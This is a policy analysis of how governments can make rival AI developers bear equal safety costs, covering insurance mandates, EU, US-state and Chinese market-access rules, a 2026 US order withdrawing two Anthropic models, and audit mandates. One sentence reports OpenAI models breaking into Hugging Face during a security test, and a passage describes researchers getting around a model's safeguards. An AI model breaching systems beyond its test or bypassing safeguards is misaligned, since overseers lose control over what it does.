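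An independent index would rate each developer's safety, and developers with worse ratings would pay more. If each developer had a $100 million share of the fund, and a careless one paid 14% a year while a careful one paid 10%, the difference would be $4 million a year. That is about half an hour of Anthropic's revenue, which seems too small to matter by itself. The audits behind the index might influence developers more than the payments would, because investors would want to see the results before putting money in.

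Defining the disaster that triggers payment is also difficult. Waiting for a court judgment would be accurate but slow, while paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining a certain amount of resources without permission, would be fast but might miss the real harm. Reti and Weil suggest setting money aside after the event and paying it out after the judgment.

They acknowledge that an AI disaster would probably also make AI shares fall, so investors would lose on the bonds and on other investments at the same time. They also argue that a lack of buyers at a plausible price would signal that the risk was higher than developers had assumed. It might equally mean that investors did not want to risk both losses at once.

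### Making rivals pay for one another

Friedman proposes making frontier developers jointly liable for damages that a bankrupt rival cannot pay. If a developer caused $125 billion of damage and could pay only $25 billion before it failed, the other developers would share the remaining $100 billion according to how risky each of them is. American states already use a similar system to protect the customers of failed insurers.

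This plan is appealing because a developer that might have to pay $30 billion for a careless rival's accident has a strong reason to share safety research and press for common standards. Friedman expects developers to set up mutual insurers and agree on outside audits, and would exempt such agreements from antitrust law if necessary.

Friedman's plan could also make developers less careful, because others would bear part of their losses. His main safeguard is that rivals pay nothing until the responsible company has run out of money. But he admits that letting a developer fail might be unwise if it were close to an important safety discovery, or if a less careful company would buy its assets.

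The formula for each company's share is a weaker part of the plan. Friedman suggests measuring riskiness by computing power, model size and revenue, which mostly reflect a developer's size. A large, careful company would then owe more than a small, reckless one. Rivals would also have to find out who was being reckless, and developers already struggle to judge one another's models and safeguards from outside. The plan would work better alongside audits whose results rivals could see.

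### Insurers or auditors

Several American bills would have developers hire private verifiers licensed by the government, known as independent verification organisations. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would usually choose and pay these verifiers, giving them a reason to be lenient. It recommends compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that overlooks a danger pays for the mistake, whereas a verifier loses nothing directly.

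CSIS replies that an insurer can rely on a verifier's findings and still have its own money at risk, so governments can use both verifiers and insurers. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the verifier proposal, funded the CSIS study, but the point is sound. AIUC already combines its insurance with outside tests. Insurers want clients too, and may prefer lenient findings while claims are rare. Having money at stake also helps only if the insurer covers a serious share of the loss, which no insurer currently does for frontier developers.

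A government might also leave AI safety to insurers and never build up its own expertise. Trout accepts that this could happen, but answers that private rules often work best when the government might step in, and that insurers have sometimes developed standards that governments later made compulsory. The nuclear industry has had both insurers' engineers and federal inspectors for decades, so private oversight need not replace government oversight.

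### Where cover is compulsory, and how to avoid it

No jurisdiction appears to require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes. CSIS reviewed policy in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China in September 2026 and described no such requirement. China issued guidelines in March to expand insurance for AI and other technologies, but it did so to speed up their adoption. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory insurance like that required of nuclear plant operators.

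Developers could most easily avoid a mandate through pure captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered them. The premiums stay within the corporate group, and a captive is unlikely to refuse to cover its owner. A clause allowing captives would therefore remove most of the pressure that even the narrow mandate would put on developers.

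Developers could also lobby for protection from lawsuits. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance is unlikely to work without liability. If victims cannot sue, a liability insurer has no claims to pay and no reason to demand safeguards. A failed California bill, SB 813, would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met privately written standards.

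The narrow mandate would cover only the few frontier developers, most of which could now pay $20 billion, and would leave out smaller ones that could not. Trout suggests that if the law covered smaller developers too, the required sum could rise with a company's activity.

A developer could avoid an insurance mandate by moving abroad only if the mandate depended on where the company was legally based. If the law required insurance from anyone selling a model in the country, a foreign company would need the same policy as a domestic one. The mandate would be harder to enforce for models that people can download for free, because their developers may have no sales in the country for the government to block.

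## What can a government require before an AI model may be sold in its market?

A government can make almost any safety measure a condition of doing business with people in its territory. It can require test results, published documents, or government approval of each new model. These conditions apply to the sale or use of a model, so a developer cannot avoid them by keeping its offices and training computers abroad. Market-access rules can therefore cover far more of a developer's sales than government contracts do.

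Whether these requirements put the same cost on every developer depends on whether they are general rules or decisions about individual models. The European Union and three American states have published general duties. In June 2026 the US government instead dealt with models one at a time, and Anthropic's two newest models were off the market for almost three weeks while OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.5.

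### Why the duty follows the sale

California's voters banned the sale of meat from pigs bred in cramped pens, and the Supreme Court let the ban stand in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). Californians eat a lot of pork, but few pigs are raised in the state, so the rule mostly bound farmers elsewhere. A farmer in Iowa could ignore it only by giving up Californian customers. Farmers in California had to meet it too, so neither group gained an advantage.

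The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers any company that puts a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers based outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative inside it.

A requirement that applies only when a model is sold may take effect too late, because a developer can use the model for its own research without selling it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a security test, and a point-of-sale rule would not necessarily have prevented that. As with an insurance mandate, the requirement also does not cover free models, because the government has no sale to block.

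### Bradford's five conditions

Sometimes one market's rule changes what companies do everywhere. The law professor Anu Bradford called this the "Brussels Effect" in a 2012 article and a 2020 book of that name. Companies adopt a European rule worldwide because that is cheaper than running two systems, and may then press their own governments to impose it on local rivals. Bradford gives five conditions:

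- The market is so large that leaving it would cost companies more than complying.
- Its regulators have the skill and the legal powers to enforce the rule.
- The rule is stricter than rules elsewhere.
- It applies to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, rather than to something mobile, such as capital.
- Companies cannot cheaply separate their business in that market from the rest. Bradford calls this non-divisibility.

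The mobility condition is the easiest for AI models to meet. Europe has about 450 million people, and they will not move abroad for access to a different model.

Whether a market is large enough is harder to judge, because it depends on how much the rule costs developers. In the worked example with two firms, a requirement had to cover 29% to 40% of sales when care cost 10. If care costs only 2, those thresholds fall to 17% and 24%. Europe could plausibly account for that much of a developer's sales, so it may be able to impose cheap safeguards on its own. To impose a long delay, it would probably need the United States to do the same.

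Europe has the legal powers but little practice in using them on AI models, since they are only four months old.

The rules in most of Bradford's usual examples can be ranked by strictness. A factory that meets the toughest limit on a chemical, for instance, also meets all the weaker limits. AI rules are harder to rank. China's are very strict about political content, but a developer gains nothing in Europe by making its model refuse questions about Chinese politics. China's rules therefore have little chance of spreading in this way, however large its market.

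### Can a developer keep a separate version for one market?

The answer depends on the safeguard. A developer cannot easily limit trained-in safeguards or security for the weights to one market, just as it cannot easily limit them to versions for government customers. Testing is just as hard to limit to one market, because a developer learns the same thing about a model's dangerous abilities wherever the customer is.

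A company can change a model's filters without changing the underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with two sets of safeguards. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners. A company that can run two versions for two kinds of customer could run a third for one country. It could also show a notice such as "you are talking to an AI" only to users in Europe.

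Companies can extend one market's rules to all their customers or limit them to that market, and the EU's data protection regulation led to both responses. When it took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the regulation's main rights to customers worldwide. Facebook rewrote its contracts so that about 1.5 billion users outside Europe no longer dealt with its Irish subsidiary, which put them outside the regulation's scope.

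Developers can use billing addresses and internet connections to sort customers by location, which is much easier than sorting them by nationality. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, and the company cut off everyone because it could not check nationality in real time; a Canadian living in Ohio looks like any other customer there. Nationality is an unusual dividing line, so the episode does not show that AI models are indivisible. Anthropic has also since changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship data, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). With that information and more than a few hours' notice, it might have kept serving Americans.

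Anthropic's response is better evidence that one market's demand can spread. To satisfy the American government, it trained a new filter, which it says blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique that had worried officials. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Fable 5 returned with the filter for users worldwide, so customers in India got a safeguard that only the American government had demanded. Anthropic could have limited the filter to one country but evidently did not think that worthwhile.

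A developer can also release a model months earlier in one market than in another. Bradford's Brussels effect is therefore likely to be strongest for testing, security and documentation requirements, weaker for filters, and weakest for release delays.

### The EU's duties on general-purpose models

The AI Act has two tiers of duties for these models. All developers must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act relaxes some of these duties for open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

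The Act states these duties in general terms, and a code of practice gives the details. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety and security chapter, a developer writes a framework for managing severe risks and sends the EU's AI Office a report on each new model, normally before release, but does not have to wait for approval.

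Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the EU's AI Act, but they have to show that they comply in another way.

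The EU AI Act's duties for model developers began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2026. For that first year, a careless developer could put off costs that a conscientious one bore, with little risk. The AI Office can now demand documents, examine models and order a developer to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For Anthropic, the maximum would be about $2 billion if a full year's revenue matched its third-quarter pace. A fine that large is enough to make a company pay for tests and paperwork. A company might still prefer the fine to a long delay, but the Act also lets the Commission take a model off the market.

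In 2026 the EU changed much of the Act's timetable through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, but it left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged.

| Date | What starts to apply | Effect of the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on new general-purpose models | None |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Office's power to enforce those duties; disclosure rules for chatbots and generated content | Start date kept |
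| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent | Added |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties on general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 | None |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems, such as many used in hiring | Postponed by 16 months |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products | Postponed by 12 months |

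The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the new dates. The amendments also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of products built on a model from the same company, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. A single regulator should treat rivals more alike than 27 national ones would.

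The postponement treated companies less equally. EU governments gave it final approval on 29 June 2026 and it took effect on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The original deadline for high-risk systems was six days later, on 2 August. Companies that had prepared on time had already paid to comply, while those that had bet on a delay got another 16 months. This will make the next deadline less credible.

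### Three American states

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for frontier AI developers. The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report on their models and tell state officials about serious incidents. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains how the laws differ in scope.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
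|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; yearly outside audits from 2028 |
| Link to the state | No minimum activity stated | Frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" there | No minimum activity stated, but a developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before developing, deploying or operating a model there |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

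New York's law has the clearest wording. It covers a developer with no office in the state if its model runs there, as almost any popular chatbot would, so a developer could not avoid the law by moving its headquarters from San Francisco to Austin. California's law does not state what connection a developer must have with the state, so a company with neither staff nor customers there could dispute whether it is covered. This hardly matters for the leading developers, which have both staff and customers in California.

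Illinois comes closest to a condition of entry. A developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, but no official has to approve the statement.

These laws mostly require disclosure, so their effects are hard to confine to one state. People in Ohio can read a safety framework that a company publishes for California. DLA Piper thinks the three laws arguably amount to an emerging national standard. That standard covers paperwork more than safeguards, though a developer that breaks its own published framework risks a penalty. Anthropic takes in $1 million of revenue about every eight minutes, so bad publicity is likely to deter it more than a fine of that size.

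### China's filing and security assessment

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Before launch, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This covers most chatbots in practice.

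The developer first tests its own service. Officials published a technical standard for this in 2024, and a national standard has since replaced it. The 2024 version lists 31 risks, from incitement against the state to discrimination and infringement of trade secrets. The developer must write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The developer also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95% of them. To discourage excessive caution, the standard allows the model to refuse no more than 5% of another set of questions, which cover sensitive but legitimate subjects.

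The company sends its results to the regulator's provincial office, which can run its own tests before passing the application to Beijing. The regulator publishes lists of services that have completed the process. A company that builds a product on a filed model usually goes through a simpler local registration, so the heavier burden falls on the model's developer. This avoids the problem Laufer and colleagues warned about, in which a weak rule binds only the company adapting the model.

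China's rule sets numerical pass marks, which makes it more precise than the American clause on government purchases, whose first draft required no score. But officials still decide when to accept a filing. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, argues that registration turned into licensing and that the state now has a veto over which AI products its citizens can use. The institute was warning against similar powers in Washington, but its description fits China's procedure.

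China's measures do little about the race among frontier AI developers. Most of the tests concern what a chatbot tells the public, and the measures don't cover research or services that the Chinese public cannot use. A Chinese developer can therefore sell a model abroad without meeting the domestic conditions. Within China, rival developers bear similar costs, provided officials process their filings equally fast.

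### Early access in the United States

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary system in three steps. First, the head of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Finally, the government and the developer choose which partners get early access.

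An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. The signed order also rules out using these provisions to create compulsory licensing.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the system focuses on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, not on matters such as making AI follow human values. The system would apparently not cover a model that was outstanding at biology but ordinary at hacking.

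A 30-day wait could still be the most expensive condition any of these governments has asked for. Anthropic earns about $5.5 billion in 30 days, though a review would cost it only part of that. If the wait applied to every developer, it would also slow AI development as a whole a little, unlike the documentation rules in Europe and the states.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using them. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

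The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards. Officials and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor flaws. In its own tests, every other model it tried, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but officials could easily have checked it. They lifted the order on 30 June, after the company had added its new filter, and access returned the next day.

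The letter relied on export controls, which the US government had used for AI chips but never to restrict access to a model. Under these rules, the Commerce Department can tell a single company that it needs a licence, with immediate effect and no public consultation. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible but uncertain. When someone in Toronto uses Fable, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and the government has not traditionally treated remote use of software as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls the rules "a strained fit". No court ruled on the question, because Anthropic negotiated instead of suing.

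### GPT-5.6 and the case for calling it licensing

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6. On 26 June it released the model to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request and that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). The administration cleared a wide release on 8 July.

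By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in Lawfare, described a "de facto" licensing system. Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the liberal Center for American Progress, gives the reasons in its article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A licensing authority sets the standard and decides who may use a product early and when the public may have it. The administration had done all three by July, and OpenAI agreed to its request two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion in June.

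The strongest public evidence comes from two companies in one summer, and OpenAI's restriction lasted only 12 days. A future administration or a judge could end the practice quickly. Still, Conner's description of the incentives seems right, because a developer that declines a voluntary review now has to consider that it could lose its foreign customers on a few hours' notice.

In one way the arrangement is worse for developers than a licence, which normally protects its holder. Anthropic gave the government access to Fable before release and worked with officials to test its safeguards, but the model was banned three days after launch. The Brennan Center (2026) noted that the ban came before the testing process in the executive order existed, so Anthropic had no set standard to meet.

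Developers still have no published standard that a model must meet to pass. The administration finished its AI testing framework by 1 August and showed it to selected companies, leaving out most smaller and open-source developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked for the framework to be published. The administration later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

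### Which approach puts equal costs on rivals?

Rules known in advance come much closer to imposing the same costs on every developer. Each developer can work out what it must do and see that its competitors must do the same. That knowledge can change behaviour, because in the middle range of the worked example a firm takes care only if it expects its rival to. The costs are never exactly equal, though. A 200-page safety report is a bigger burden for a company with 300 employees than for Google, which is one reason lawmakers put the heavier duties on the largest developers or the most powerful models.

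Decisions on individual models tend to affect developers unevenly, even when officials act in good faith. No developer can fully prevent jailbreaks, so the company that loses its model is the one whose jailbreak the government heard about. Any developer could harm a competitor by finding jailbreaks in its models and reporting them. Such decisions also make it risky for developers to be open about their models' dangers. Anthropic had drawn attention to its models' hacking abilities and restricted access to the most dangerous version, and a rival might conclude from what happened in June that it should publicise less.

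Unpredictable enforcement could in principle spread costs fairly, as random tax audits do, if every company ran the same risk. It is hard to believe that every company ran the same risk of an order like the one in June. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and the Defense Secretary, whose department was already fighting Anthropic in court, publicly celebrated the decision. While Fable was unavailable, customers could switch to a rival's model that Anthropic said had the same weakness, so the order may have shifted sales to a rival without improving safety.

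Governments can act faster with case-by-case powers. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and could not enforce its duties on models until 2026, whereas the American letter took effect within hours. Officials will also face dangers that no published rule covers, and case-by-case powers let them respond. There is a fair case for classifying the test questions, as with GSA's secret benchmarks, but not the rules on who must take the test and what happens if a model fails.

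Some of the people who objected to the June order would keep the government's power to restrict models but change how officials use it. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent law that applies equally to all frontier developers. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn the decision. Such an order would still apply to one company at a time, but that company could argue in court that a competitor's equally dangerous model was still on sale.

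## What do audit mandates require, and can paid auditors be trusted?

A rule puts the same cost on every developer only if someone checks that they all follow it. American lawmakers increasingly want private auditors to do this. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, starting in 2028. The auditors will mostly check whether a company followed its own safety plan, so a company with a vague plan can pass easily. The company will also choose and pay its auditor. Economists who studied that arrangement at factories in India found that most factories breaking a pollution limit had clean audit reports.

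### Three things an audit can check

People use the word "audit" for jobs that differ a great deal in difficulty:

- **Did the company keep its own promises?** If a developer's safety framework says that it tests each model for help with biological weapons before release, the auditor looks for the test records and their dates.
- **Did it meet a standard that someone else wrote?** A security standard might require two people to approve any copying of a model's weights. The auditor checks whether the company's systems enforce this.
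- **Is the model safe enough?** The auditor has to test the model and its safeguards, and then judge whether the remaining danger is acceptable.

An experienced accountant could do much of the work of checking whether a developer has kept its promises, but judging safety requires rare technical skill and some agreement on how safe is safe enough.

Auditing developers against their own promises also affects competition, because it is harder on those that promise more. Suppose one developer promises that outsiders will test every new model for four weeks, while its rival writes only that it may seek outside advice. If both skip outside testing, the first fails its audit and the second passes. Both therefore have a reason to promise less. An outside standard avoids this problem because both must meet the same requirements.

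Checking whether developers keep their promises still has some value, because some developers will take care only if they expect their rivals to. A trustworthy audit would at least show them whether a rival follows its published plan.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires frontier developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year to hire an outside auditor every year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

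The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the section of the Act that requires it to publish and follow a safety framework and to report on each new model. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer defines dangerous abilities, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of models it uses only internally. The section also requires the developer to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

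Some of these duties are the same for every company, but they mostly cover what a company must write down and disclose. Each developer decides how demanding its framework will be. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that the audit does not assess a model's abilities or whether its safeguards are adequate. It adds that several existing frameworks contain statements too vague to audit, such as "we may also solicit external expert input".

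The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements where needed. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. This assessment may be the most useful part, because a framework has little effect if the head of safety cannot stop a release. The report names everyone who worked on the audit, discloses their conflicts of interest and explains the method. The lead auditor signs it.

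The Act gives auditors access to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. The developer may require them to read it on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer does the redacting itself, on grounds such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that material.

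DLA Piper points out that no provision gives a state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. But the Act exempts unredacted reports in officials' possession from public-records requests, so the legislature seems to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps during an investigation. Developers must keep the unredacted report for as long as they deploy a frontier model, plus five years, so it should still exist if a court asks for it.

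These limits matter most when an auditor finds something serious. Suppose a developer released a model before finishing a test of its hacking ability. The developer would have a plausible reason to remove the details, since they might help attackers. Officials might then learn that there was a deviation but not how bad it was.

Anthropic proposed giving evaluators more freedom in its June 2026 plan for federal legislation, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes at length. The evaluator would publish its own review of a developer's risk report, stating whether the developer's redactions were appropriate and whether the evaluator disagreed with the report's main claims. Evaluators could not reveal confidential information but would otherwise be largely free to publish their concerns.

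The law firm Cooley warns developers that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. This is ordinary legal advice, but after cyberattacks, similar concerns have led lawyers to discourage investigators from writing down what went wrong. Fear of litigation also makes employees less likely to speak openly to auditors, and audits work best when they do.

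### California's laws about auditors

An early version of California's 2025 frontier AI law would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year and send the results to the attorney general, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the law. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that regulate AI auditors without requiring any frontier developer to hire one.

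California's SB 813 stalled in May 2025, but senators revived it in January 2026 and both houses approved a rewritten version on 30 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI wrote that the bill had failed, but that is true only of a provision that would have protected developers from some lawsuits.

The shield got weaker as the bill changed:

- The version of March 2025 gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model that an approved private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025).
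- Another version told courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, though a victim could try to prove otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes summaries of the bill's successive versions.
- Under the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can show the jury a good audit, and the victim can presumably show it a bad one.

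The final law requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria for approving independent verification organisations (IVOs) by January 2028. IVOs must be expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. The companies they assess may pay them market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors would probably face less antitrust risk discussing standards in these groups than in a meeting of their own.

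AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of the AI controls a company needs to comply with state law without first joining a public register. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor:

- may not audit its own work, or take on a client if a financial or business tie would reasonably impair its independence;
- may not assign someone who had a material role in the audited work as the client's employee during the previous 12 months;
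- must state in its report what it could not assess and where the evidence had gaps;
- must keep its records for ten years, and may not punish employees who report misconduct.

The agency can remove an auditor that breaks these rules, after giving it a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's standards instead of the rules on reports and independence.

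The legislature weakened one safeguard before passing the law. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after an audit. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so they can start negotiating as soon as it ends. The law also requires the auditor to give its report to the client, not to the state or the public.

For now, the two laws do little to make rivals bear the same costs, since a frontier developer can ignore the system. They would matter more if California later required audits, because approved auditors and rules for them would already exist.

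### Connecticut's pilot and the FRONTIER Act

Connecticut's AI law of 27 May 2026 sets up a pilot programme for private verification. The state's consumer-protection department can approve up to five verifiers, and an outside institute evaluates the results. According to an analysis for the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), the verifiers check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. The Institute for Law & AI says certification will help a company in court but won't fully protect it.

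The most ambitious American proposal is a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July 2026, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its strictest duties would apply to "very large" developers, which PolicyRisk describes as having $5 billion in revenue and spending $10 billion on AI development.

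These developers would have to undergo continuing assessments by federally licensed IVOs. According to BillTrack50's summary, the assessments are meant to ensure that developers' frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risks. This test is much harder than the one in Illinois because a developer could follow a weak framework perfectly and still get a bad assessment.

An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, shows how the federal government might supervise the IVOs. A federal centre would have licensed them, set their conflict-of-interest rules, received their findings and referred problems to the attorney general. It could also have suspended or revoked their licences.

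BillTrack50 lists the bill's referral to committee as its latest action. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The bill would also override some state laws on AI audits, so its passage could end the Illinois requirement.

| | Must developers have an audit? | What does the auditor check? | Who approves the auditor? |
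|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Yes, every year from 2028 | Compliance with the developer's own framework and with disclosure duties | No licence in the audit provisions |
| California | No | Risks of AI systems, or controls needed to comply with state law | State agency approves IVOs and registers auditors |
| Connecticut | Pilot programme | Compliance with state AI and privacy laws | Consumer-protection department, up to five verifiers |
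| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, for very large developers | Whether the framework adequately reduces catastrophic risk | Federal government |

### How sure can an auditor be?

Two auditors can both give a developer a clean report even if one only read documents the company supplied and the other spent months interviewing staff and testing systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell such audits apart.

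- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions about one particular system.
- **Level 2** gives the auditor more confidential information. The auditor takes less on trust and examines the risks of the company as a whole.
- **Level 3** leaves still fewer of the company's claims unchecked, across all its relevant systems and procedures.
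- **Level 4** lets the auditor rule out that the company is deceiving them about anything important.

Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 for frontier AI in general and Level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. They say Levels 3 and 4, half of their own scale, are not yet feasible. Many of them work for organisations that assess models or promote auditing, so they have an interest in seeing the field grow. Their statement about Levels 3 and 4 is more believable because it goes against that interest.

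Even a good audit today could not rule out deception by a determined company, which is a serious limit if rivals are to rely on audits as proof that nobody is cheating. It could make deception harder, since the company would have to mislead an expert with access to its records and staff.

The Illinois audit does not fully match any one level of the scale. Like a Level 2 audit, it gives the auditor access to confidential documents and covers company-wide controls, but the Act does not require the auditor to test a model. The Act also does not set a level of confidence, although readers can learn something from the auditor's required description of its methods.

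A yearly audit also goes out of date quickly. A developer that releases a model every three months would release about four between audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want deep reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily. They also want findings to expire automatically once their assumptions no longer hold.

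### Factory audits in Gujarat

The main objection to paid audits is that an auditor who finds too many problems may lose the client. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, a state in western India, where many polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment. They divided 473 factories at random into two groups. The 240 factories in one group went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the other 233, the experiment changed the auditors' incentives:

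- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee, which was high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of factories and took the same measurements again. These visits are known as back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

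Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the dust and soot in their smoke, but independent measurements put the true share at 59%. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, which suggests that many auditors made them up.

With the new incentives, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Auditors who worked in both groups reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so their false reports had more to do with incentives than with a lack of skill.

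Factories in the reformed group also cut their pollution, by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. If pollution followed a bell curve, that would move a factory from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The cuts came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most reason to fear penalties. Truthful reports probably helped because the regulator could act on them. Illinois officials will be only partly able to do that if the reports they see are redacted.

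Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the whole package worked, but it does not show how much each part contributed. A legislature that adopted central payment without back-checks therefore could not count on the same result.

The comparison with AI has other limits. Smoke has a legal maximum, and a second engineer can measure it again. Back-checks could work similarly for factual questions, such as whether a developer finished a test before release or who could copy the weights. They would work less well for judging whether safeguards are adequate, because two honest experts might disagree.

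The pressure on AI auditors could be worse in one respect, because there are only a few frontier developers. Gujarat had hundreds of factories, so an auditor that lost one client could find another. An AI auditor with four equally large clients would lose a quarter of its income if one left, and the other three might hear why.

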